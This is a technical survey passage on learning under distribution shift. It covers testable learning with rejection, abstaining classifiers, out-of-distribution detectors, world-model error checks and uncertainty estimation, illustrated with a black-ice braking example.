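A learner can do better if it is allowed to refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new ones. It either rejects the batch or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution is at most ε.
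- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the definition by rejecting everything. The basic version does not restrict the new inputs, but it assumes that one rule from a known class gives the right answers in both datasets. Because of this assumption, the theorem of Garg and colleagues does not apply.

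Halfspaces, rules that split the inputs along a flat boundary, show how such a test can work. Suppose the boundary is a line through the origin and the training data fix its angle to within one degree. The class of a point is then uncertain only inside a narrow wedge around the line. The learner accepts if few of the new points fall into the wedge. Points far from the training data can pass if they lie outside it.

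For more complicated classes, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of input features. The learner rejects if the moments of the new inputs differ from those of the training inputs. If they match, a polynomial that approximates the right rule on the training data also approximates it on the new data, as long as the rule lies between two polynomials that are close together.

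Certification can take far more time than learning. When training data are normally distributed and there is no shift, known algorithms can learn convex sets in d dimensions in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d. Klivans and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a learner that also certifies its classifier under shift needs time that grows like 2 to the power d.

When no rule in the class fits both datasets perfectly, the guarantee contains an extra term:

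λ = min over f of [ error of f on the training data + error of f on the new data ].

λ measures how poorly the best single classifier fits both distributions at once. Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on λ. This guarantee is empty for black ice. Suppose every training image shows a grippy road and every new image looks the same but shows a slippery one. A classifier that is right about a given image in one dataset is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 100%. Because the images have the same distribution, completeness also requires the learner to accept.

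These first results cover the prediction of classes, so they don't apply to a number such as a braking distance. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to regression, the prediction of numbers. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on the new data is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the training data and λ now uses the same measure of error. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs stay within a bounded region and extreme values are rare enough. The running time grows quickly for deeper networks, so the algorithm is still impractical for large world models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also prove that the learner needs some limit on the size of the right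 answers in the new data.

For classification, the term opt turned out to be avoidable. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound:

error on new data ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy.

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from the training inputs to the new ones, in how often the classifier disagrees with some rule in the class. A learner can estimate it without labels. The shiny-road example has only four possible rules, and the largest increase comes from the rule "never slippery", which disagrees with the classifier on every shiny road. Shiny roads make up 60% of the training roads and 84% of the new ones, so the discrepancy is 24 points. Under label shift, λ is 20% + 12% = 32%, and the bound is 76%, although the true error is 12%.

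Stavropoulos replaces the training error and the discrepancy with a single quantity, shift multiaccuracy. To compute it, subtract each rule's training error from the classifier's disagreement with that rule on the new inputs, then take the largest result. For the shiny roads it is 84% − 50% = 34 points, and the bound falls to 66%. A learner can minimise this quantity directly, since computing it requires no labels from the new data. But the bound still includes λ, which in general nobody can estimate without such labels. Under covariate shift λ would be 43% instead of 32%, and the car cannot tell which applies.

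### Refusing single inputs

Rejecting a whole batch is wasteful if only some of the inputs are strange. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead lets a classifier abstain on individual inputs, even if an adversary chose them. It too assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class and does not change.

Suppose a battery works only between two unknown temperatures. It worked in tests at 5, 12 and 20 °C and failed at −10 and 40 °C. Every rule that fits these tests predicts that the battery works between 5 and 20 °C and fails below −10 °C and above 40 °C. The learner makes those predictions and abstains between −10 and 5 °C and between 20 and 40 °C, where the rules disagree.

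If every test had failed, the working range could lie in any gap between the tested temperatures. The learner would then look at the new inputs together, abstain in any gap that contains more than k of them, and predict failure everywhere else. It would abstain in those gaps because predicting failure there could be wrong for every input in the gap. It would make at most k errors, because the working range fits inside one gap.

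Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to other classes. It trains a classifier h, then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule. The right rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data, so if h were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the search would have continued.

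With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled new ones, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution and misclassifies at most 2ε* of the new inputs, where

ε* = √( 8d · ln(2n) / n ) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is 2 for intervals such as the battery's working range. With 100,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, ε* is about 4.5%, so the guarantee allows errors on 9% of the new inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no method can improve on the square root. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as much data, compared with about 10 times when there is no shift.

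There is no guarantee that the classifier will answer often. The share of new inputs on which it abstains is at most its share on training inputs plus the distance between the two distributions. If the distributions have nothing in common, the classifier could abstain on everything and still satisfy this bound. In one experiment, a classifier trained on handwritten lower-case letters had to classify a mixture of lower and upper case. A version of the algorithm that uses no labels abstained mostly on the capitals.

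Rejectron would probably abstain on pink roads if the car met enough of them and the class contained a rule that treats pink roads differently. It would not abstain on black ice that looks exactly like a dry road in its training data, because it never abstains on an input from that data. The guarantee doesn't apply in this case because it assumes that the right rule stays the same, and the right rule for an icy road is different.

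Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient method for refusing whole batches can be turned into an efficient method for refusing single inputs, and vice versa, even though refusing single inputs looks harder. The result applies when the training distribution may be anything. A learner that rejects a batch has found some difference between the training inputs and the new ones. Their method amplifies this difference until it divides the inputs into regions. In some regions nearly all inputs are new, and the classifier abstains. In others the batch learner accepts and supplies a classifier. The remaining regions contain so few new inputs that errors there add little to the total error.

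The equivalence also implies that an efficient method that works for every training distribution would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if it handled only halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner choose points and receive their correct labels before it sees the new inputs. It can then efficiently learn a halfspace and when to abstain, whatever the training and test distributions are. However, these labels are feedback, and someone who knows the correct rule has to provide them.

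## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and implausible predictions

Most OOD detectors in use lack guarantees like Rejectron's. They compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score can come from a classifier's output, its internal features, or a separate model of the training inputs. Some newer detectors score a world model's predictions instead of its inputs.

### How a detector scores an input

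The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier's last step, the softmax function, turns its raw outputs into probabilities for the classes it knows. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

s(x) = max over c of p(y = c | x).

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed treating a low probability for the predicted class as a sign of an unfamiliar input. They warned against taking this probability literally, because a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. Still, when a real digit was paired with a noise image, the digit had the higher confidence 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.90).

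AUROC makes detectors easy to compare because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but it ignores how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one road in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar roads but gives a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 roads, it catches 90 unfamiliar ones and gives 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Along with AUROC, many papers report the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones.

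Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, look at the classifier's features instead, the list of numbers f(x) that it computes just before its output. They average the features of each class c in the training data to get a class mean μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The score is

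M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score higher. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the features usually vary more. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10.

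Lee and colleagues tested this score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The AUROC was 0.90 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.94 for the Mahalanobis score. Slightly adjusting the input and combining scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.99. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on a version of the method that first scales all feature vectors to the same length.

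### Why a classifier can miss the unknown

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such refinements cannot fix the underlying problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. Training a classifier rewards only features that help to separate the known classes.
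3. An input from an unknown class can share those features with a known class, so its distance from the training data in feature space can be small.
4. The classifier's probabilities compare the known classes with one another. Uncertainty among them means that the label is in doubt, which is not evidence of a new distribution.
5. Some unfamiliar inputs will therefore look ordinary to the detector, and some ordinary inputs will look unfamiliar, however well the classifier does its own job.

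To illustrate the third step, they trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The task had never required features that tell a dog from a cat, and the two overlapped almost entirely in feature space. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. This contradicts the assumption, which Diers and Pigorsch (2022) call reasonable in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, that a well-trained network will not reach a clear decision on unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are familiar, but the right label is ambiguous,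 and confidence-based scores separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A network trained on a thousand classes has to learn many more features than one trained on three. To find out how much that helps, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features, then measured its AUROC on further images. This classifier is an oracle because it learns from labels that a real detector never has. They used its remaining error to estimate the irreducible error, which no detector using these features could avoid. On unknown classes that resemble ImageNet's, this error was above 5% even for the largest network, which had been trained on internet-scale data. The estimate isn't a strict bound, because a nonlinear oracle might do better and earlier layers may contain more information. Lee and colleagues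 had found that features from earlier layers sometimes work better than those from the last layer for detecting unfamiliar images.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they give weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But those directions made detection worse on other sets. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap when measuring how a network's features change as parts of it are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels closed the gap. The network often contains the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but locating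 it requires examples of those inputs.

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies:

- **Ensembles** and related methods estimate uncertainty from how far plausible models disagree. That disagreement shrinks as training data grow, even though unfamiliar things remain just as common. In a test with a statistical approximation to this kind of uncertainty, more training data made detection worse, until it was about as good as with a single model.
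- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on a separate collection of outliers. It improved the detection of most unknown classes. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or had distortions such as fog or blur.
- **An extra class** for "anything else" works only if the examples resemble what comes later. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
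- **Scale** helps, but slowly. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, 66.5% of those images passed the maximum-softmax detector when 95% of familiar images did. For the largest network and the most difficult set, between 45% and 56% passed, depending on which confidence score the detector used.

The loss of accuracy from outlier exposure would matter on the pink road, because a driving model trained this way might become unsure of a prediction that had been correct.

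### When house numbers look more likely than the training images

To avoid these problems, a detector can use a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, and flag inputs to which the model assigns a low likelihood, p(x). This method can still miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to their own training images.

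They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to store each colour value when the model is used to compress the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per value and house numbers 2.39, or about 10,600 and 7,300 bits for a whole image. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) points out that this result can be useful, because a model trained on one kind of image may compress another kind even better.

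This is partly because house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. They therefore sit near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Nalisnick and colleagues found that making an image greyer raised its likelihood. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images get the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest. Correcting the likelihood for complexity made it much more useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

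The model never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them high likelihoods. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density, which the likelihood measures, from probability, which is roughly density times volume. For example, a model of a single number might put 99.9% of its probability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.1% in a distant one with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The density at the narrow curve's peak is about ten times that at the wide one's, yet only one sample in 1,000 comes from the narrow curve. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy a similarly thin region. This also explains why the failure does not occur in reverse, when a model trained on house numbers is tested on CIFAR-10 images. The paper's detector accepts an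 input only if its density is high and the region around it extends in enough directions.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different remedy. It checks whether the likelihoods of new inputs are typical of the training data, so an unusually high likelihood can also flag an input as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property is measured, and that this choice can be arbitrary.

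They also argue that even a perfect model of p(x) would not be the ideal detector, because the best score compares p(x) with the density of the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow bell curves centered on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true density of the familiar numbers ranks −2 and +2 as equally unusual, although unfamiliar numbers are rarely negative, and gives an AUROC of 0.86. A bad model that places the familiar numbers far to the left ranks larger numbers as more unusual and reaches 0.92. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal score when unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possibilities, a condition nobody can count on in practice.

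Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have the same weakness. To detect unfamiliar images, one can add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliarity. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that even an ideal denoiser can reconstruct unfamiliar images better than familiar ones if the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise. In its simplest example, the training data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser places the point midway between the sheets, where the unfamiliar data lie.

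### What the detectors do catch

Still, a detector can be useful even if it answers the wrong question, since many unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in ways that almost any score picks up. For text summarisation, the detector in *AP-OOD* (2026) reached AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99. DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly a diffusion model's internal features react to small changes in the input. It averaged 0.897 over 12 pairs of datasets, where plain diffusion likelihood averaged 0.584. Its results vary widely from pair to pair:

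| Training images | Unfamiliar images | DUO's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | House numbers | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | 0.544 |

Large departures from the training data are mostly easy to detect, while small ones are difficult. The faces in the last row are a partial exception, though CIFAR-100 includes classes of people. Another detector, DiffPath, reached 0.887 on that pair but scored 0.328 when it was trained on house numbers and tested on faces. To choose between the two detectors, a user would have to know what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

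Some apparent detector failures come from flawed tests. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but they had been in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Confidence also gives some information about errors on familiar inputs, and for checking a world model, detecting errors matters more than detecting where an input came from. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image had higher confidence than a misclassified one in 93% of pairs. But confidence was less useful for detecting unfamiliar data that resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, confidence distinguished tweets from the newspaper's text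 with an AUROC of 0.80, but blogs with an AUROC of only 0.61. The tagger's average confidence on the blogs was 93%.

### Checking the predicted state

A familiar input can still lead to an absurd prediction, which an input detector would not notice. MEND, the detector by Alrasheed and colleagues, examines the predicted next state instead. They distinguish two types of error:

- **Type S, an unreachable state:** no action could lead from the present state to the predicted one. Passing through a wall is an example.
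- **Type A, an incorrect action outcome:** the predicted state is reachable, but not by the action taken. If a driver brakes gently and the model predicts the result of an emergency stop, the error is of this type.

MEND looks for type S errors with a score network. In this context, a "score" is the direction in which a state would have to change to become more plausible most quickly, together with how strong that pull is. Training uses only real transitions from a state z to the next state z′. The researchers add random noise to z′ and train the network to point back toward the real state by minimising

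L = E[ σ² · ‖ s(z′ + σε | z, σ) + ε/σ ‖² ],

where ε is the random noise, σ is its strength, s is the network's output and E is the average over transitions and noise. The error is smallest when s matches −ε/σ as closely as possible, which points from the noisy state back to the real one. To check a world model, MEND feeds its predicted state into the same network. If the resulting arrow is long, the prediction is far from any state that could plausibly follow. The network needs no examples of wrong predictions, although its scores are measured relative to those of predictions known to be correct.

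Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on a world model that represents each image as 196 patches. In the Wall environment, an agent has to get around a wall, and in PointMaze, it moves through a maze. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. MEND detected wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a single bell curve fitted to valid states. The agent takes up only a small part of the maze image, so it is hard to judge the state as a whole. MEND was better at locating the wrong patches in PointMaze, with a score of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.50.

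MEND misses type A errors because its network receives the present and predicted states but not the action. To catch these errors, Alrasheed and colleagues added a second network that infers the action from the two states and compares it with the action taken. Its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. The world model had used the action to make its prediction, so even a wrong prediction usually looked consistent with that action. Giving the action to the score network didn't help either; the AUROC was 0.80. The researchers expect the action check to be more useful in environments where chance plays a part. Sommer and Schilling's model may have made a type A error when it predicted that a robot gripper would pick up a cube and the gripper missed, since a slightly different movement could have succeeded.

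### The detectors on the road

An input detector can detect black ice only if the image differs from one of dry asphalt, for instance by a faint sheen. But learning braking distances from dry roads does not require a network to represent the sheen, just as training on cats did not require the other network to learn about dogs. If the network's features omit the sheen, the Mahalanobis score will miss it. A generative model of the pixels would still receive the sheen as input, but it might assign the image a higher likelihood because the road surface looks slightly smoother. Fresh snow could cause the same problem, because a nearly uniform white road is a simple image.

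On the pink road, a pixel-based detector would probably raise a false alarm because of the unusual colour. A feature-based detector might not, if the braking network had learned to ignore colour. Li and colleagues criticise this insensitivity to unneeded features. It would be an advantage here, but the same training also teaches the network to ignore the sheen on ice.

MEND's score network might flag an error if the world model predicted that the pink road would turn grey a moment later, because roads don't change colour while a car is driving on them. But if the encoder had already encoded the road as grey, the current and predicted states would both look normal, and there would be no change to flag.

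On black ice, no use of the brakes can stop the car in 14 m, so by MEND's definitions the prediction is a type S error, the type MEND is meant to catch. But a score network trained on dry-road transitions would rate the prediction as plausible, because cars in its training data do stop in 14 m. Adding icy roads to that data would not be enough if the latent state still had no entry for friction. The network would then rate both 14 m and 98 m as plausible, and its scores would not show which one applied to the road ahead.

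## Estimating uncertainty about the world model

A world model that rates both 14 m and 98 m as plausible braking distances could still be useful if it reported both, because the driver could then slow down. Several methods estimate this kind of uncertainty in a model's predictions. However, uncertainty has two sources, and a model can also be wrong without being uncertain.

### Chance, ignorance and error

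Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, so more data cannot remove it. Even on the same dry road, a car braking from 50 km/h might stop after 13.8 m one time and 14.2 m the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could fill. A model trained only on dry roads has no information about braking on snow, but a few dozen stops on snow would supply some.

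Error is the gap between the prediction and what happens. The best possible prediction for a fair coin is 50% heads, which is maximally uncertain but not mistaken. On black ice, a model can predict 14 m with almost no uncertainty of either kind and be off by 84 m.

A single probability does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model generating a statement about digit 5641 of π. The model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because many other statements would also be true, such as that the digit is odd.

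### How an ensemble measures disagreement

A widely used estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from an ensemble of separately trained models. It works in four steps:

1. Several networks start from different random weights and train on the same data.
2. Where examples are plentiful, training pushes all the networks towards nearly the same output.
3. Where examples are scarce, little in the training corrects a network's output, which then depends largely on its starting weights. The networks therefore tend to differ.
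4. For a new input, the spread of their outputs serves as the estimate.

If each member i of an ensemble predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second, the disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

On a dry road, five members might predict mean braking distances of 13.8, 13.9, 14.0, 14.1 and 14.2 m, which have a standard deviation of 0.14 m. On snow they might predict 9, 14, 15, 22 and 30 m, with a standard deviation of 7.3 m. Such disagreement is a clear warning that the predictions are unreliable, but it may not show how wrong they are. The actual distance on snow is 49 m, longer than any of the five predictions.

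The same method works on latent states. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks to predict a world model's next latent state and measured how much the five predicted distributions differed.

### Mistakes that all members share

Ensemble members trained only on dry roads can all predict the same 14 m on black ice. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports that disagreement also stayed low when a slippery zone made a simulated car 1.5 times as fast as in training.

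Members can also share a limitation of their design. Suppose every member can represent only straight lines, and the training data contain many dry-road stops from 30, 50 and 70 km/h, equally many from each. All the members then learn nearly the same line, which gives a braking distance of about 44 m from 100 km/h. The actual distance is 56 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. More data from the same three speeds would make the members agree more closely without correcting this error.

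Johnson and colleagues found both problems, false agreement and persistent error, in an experiment with photographs. More than 50 people had labelled each photograph, and the task was to predict what share of them chose each label. Since these shares were known, the researchers could compare the uncertainty estimates with the actual squared errors. For an ensemble of eight networks, the estimate based on their disagreement was 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image, the error rose to 0.148, while the estimate stayed at 0.014.

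Forcing the members to differ is a limited remedy because accurate networks can't differ much. Two networks that are each right on 95% of inputs can differ on at most 10% of them. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) models this as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that encouraging diversity harms ensembles of large networks when it worsens the individual members. Most of these networks' predictions are already confident and correct, so pushing the members to differ also makes good predictions worse.

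### Predicting two answers to one question

Johnson and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single model by changing its training data. For each question they collect two independent answers, such as two people's labels for the same image. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. If its probabilities are already right, seeing the first answer can't improve its prediction of the second. Johnson and colleagues compare this to cheating in an exam, where only a student who doesn't know the answer gains from looking at a neighbour's paper.

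Consider a fair coin and a yes-or-no fact that the model hasn't learned. It gives both a probability of 50%. Two tosses of the coin are independent, so both come up heads 25% of the time. Two correct answers about the fact are always the same, so both are "yes" with a probability of 50%. The covariance is the probability of getting the same given answer twice, minus what it would be if the two answers were independent:

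| Question | Probability of heads or "yes" | Probability of getting it twice | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Coin that favours one unknown side 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 |
| Fixed fact the model hasn't learned | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

For the biased coin, the true probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2. Both are 0.3 away from the model's 0.5, and 0.3² is 0.09, which equals the covariance. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds for any model whose predictions for pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs it predicts with probability p occur a fraction p of the time. For such a model, the covariance equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, taken over the questions it cannot tell apart. For example, if the model predicts 50% heads with a covariance of 0.0005, at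 least 95% of the coins it cannot tell apart must have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%.

For longer answers, they compute a confidence score:

C = p(first answer is y) / p(second answer is y, given that the first was y).

C is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the unknown fact. According to the theorem, the chance that the model gives an answer that never occurs in the true distribution is, on average, at most 1 − C.

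They tested this on a small language model trained to make true statements about the digits of π. The share of false statements was usually at or slightly below 1 − C. For a digit the model had not learned, "That's an even number" scored 0.53, close to the half of digits that are even, and a statement that spelled out "seven" scored 0.094, close to the tenth of digits that are seven.

In another test, a model learned from expert routes across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model was given its location only half the time. A model trained by ordinary imitation would cross the lake at random when the location was hidden. With a limit on 1 − C, the model's routes went around the lake when the location was hidden and still crossed it when the location was given.

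In the photograph experiment, the better of two pair-trained networks estimated its error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. On the harder version, the estimated error was 0.153 and the actual error was 0.150.

### What the guarantee costs in novel situations

The theorem assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Suppose one road in ten is icy, the ice is invisible, and the training data contain two stops on each road. The model gives a long stop a probability of 0.1. Both stops on a road are long or neither is, so the covariance between them is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, which correctly estimates the model's average squared error. If winter then makes half the roads icy, the estimate is still 0.09, but the actual average squared error is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. If the training data had contained only dry roads, the estimate would have been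 nearly zero.

The two stops must also come from the same road. If the researchers in this example had paired stops from different roads that only looked alike, the covariance would have been zero and the hidden ice would have counted as chance. Real pairs may be hard to collect because a robot can rarely repeat the same moment.

For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues do not need to assume that the model is calibrated. They use a separate set of paired answers to correct its uncertainty estimates and still get a guarantee, which is impossible in general with only one answer per question. But this guarantee, too, covers only new questions from the same distribution.

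The score C should never exceed 1, but in the π experiment it sometimes reached about 10,000 or more, usually when the model had produced a malformed first answer unlike anything in its training data. The researchers therefore recommend treating scores far above 1 as warnings too.

### Confidence maps for generated video

Ensembles take a lot of compute for video models with billions of parameters. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, a method that instead adds a small network, or probe, to a model that predicts video from a starting image and a robot's actions. The probe uses the video model's internal features to estimate, for each small part of the compressed video, the probability that the prediction error is below a threshold.

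The probe trains on real robot videos, where the correct next frames are known. One of its training penalties is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the probe's stated probability that a part of the prediction is accurate, and y is 1 if it is and 0 if not. If a part is accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, so overstating confidence raises it. Because q reflects both chance and ignorance, a low value doesn't show whether more data would help.

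On familiar kinds of data, higher confidence was modestly correlated with smaller errors. The correlation was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for a version that accepts any threshold. For a third version, which sorts errors into bins, the correlation was in the wrong direction until the researchers left out the bins for large errors, which had few training examples. They also tried a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, generating several videos with one model and measuring how much the videos varied. This variation had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36 in the same comparison, but it took more computation than C3.

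For the test under unfamiliar conditions, they recorded 50 trajectories with a real WidowX 250 robot arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and a gripper with a towel or toy attached. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was about 0.10. Under extreme lighting, the video model recoloured the scene to resemble its training data, and the probe marked the recoloured areas as uncertain. This is useful because Hansen and Wang's model had similarly redrawn an unfamiliar maze with familiar walls.

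But Mei and colleagues chose attachments that did not noticeably change how the robot moved, so the test covers changes in appearance and in the objects present, with little change in the robot's dynamics. They also state that their theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution.

### Trust over many imagined steps

A planner needs an uncertainty estimate for a whole chain of predictions, and low uncertainty at one step can be misleading if an earlier step was wrong. Berger and colleagues examined this in the type of latent world model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from episodes predicted by their world model. On four simulated control tasks, they had the model predict 50 steps, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the results.

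When an episode began in an unfamiliar state, ensemble disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar episodes, even though the gap between the imagined and actual body positions kept growing. The imagined episodes had drifted towards states that were common in training, where the five networks agreed. The model also overestimated rewards, probably because many of those common states came from successful behaviour. A planner would therefore get high reward estimates and low uncertainty estimates for the episodes the model had predicted badly.

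Berger and colleagues describe their visual evidence for this drift as an observation, not a definitive finding. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states because the ensemble's members disagreed strongly about them, so the experiment left out any unfamiliar states on which the members agreed from the start.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, respond to this problem by carrying uncertainty forward. Their method applies to models that describe the next latent state with a set of categories. For each prediction, the network outputs an amount of evidence for every category. If the total evidence is S, then

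doubt = W / (W + S),

where W is a fixed number, usually 2. In a simple lookup table, S would be the number of times the agent had taken that action in that state, so eight experiences would give a doubt of 0.2 and none would give a doubt of 1. A neural network has no such counter. Wen and colleagues approximate one by penalising evidence during training, so that it remains only where real transitions support it.

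Trust in a step is roughly one minus its doubt, and trust in an imagined episode is the product of the trust in each of its steps. In one of the paper's examples, doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 of an eight-step episode and 0.01 elsewhere. Trust in the episode falls to 0.61 and then 0.37, and it stays there even though the later steps look familiar. The agent gives less weight to rewards that come after a doubtful step.

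They tested this signal on four world models and compared it with 17 others. In one test, they opened a maze room that had been sealed during training. The doubt signal distinguished views of the new room from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96, depending on the world model. On DreamerV3, it scored 0.77, while an ensemble of three models scored 0.21. The room had familiar walls, and the ensemble rated it as more familiar than the rest of the maze.

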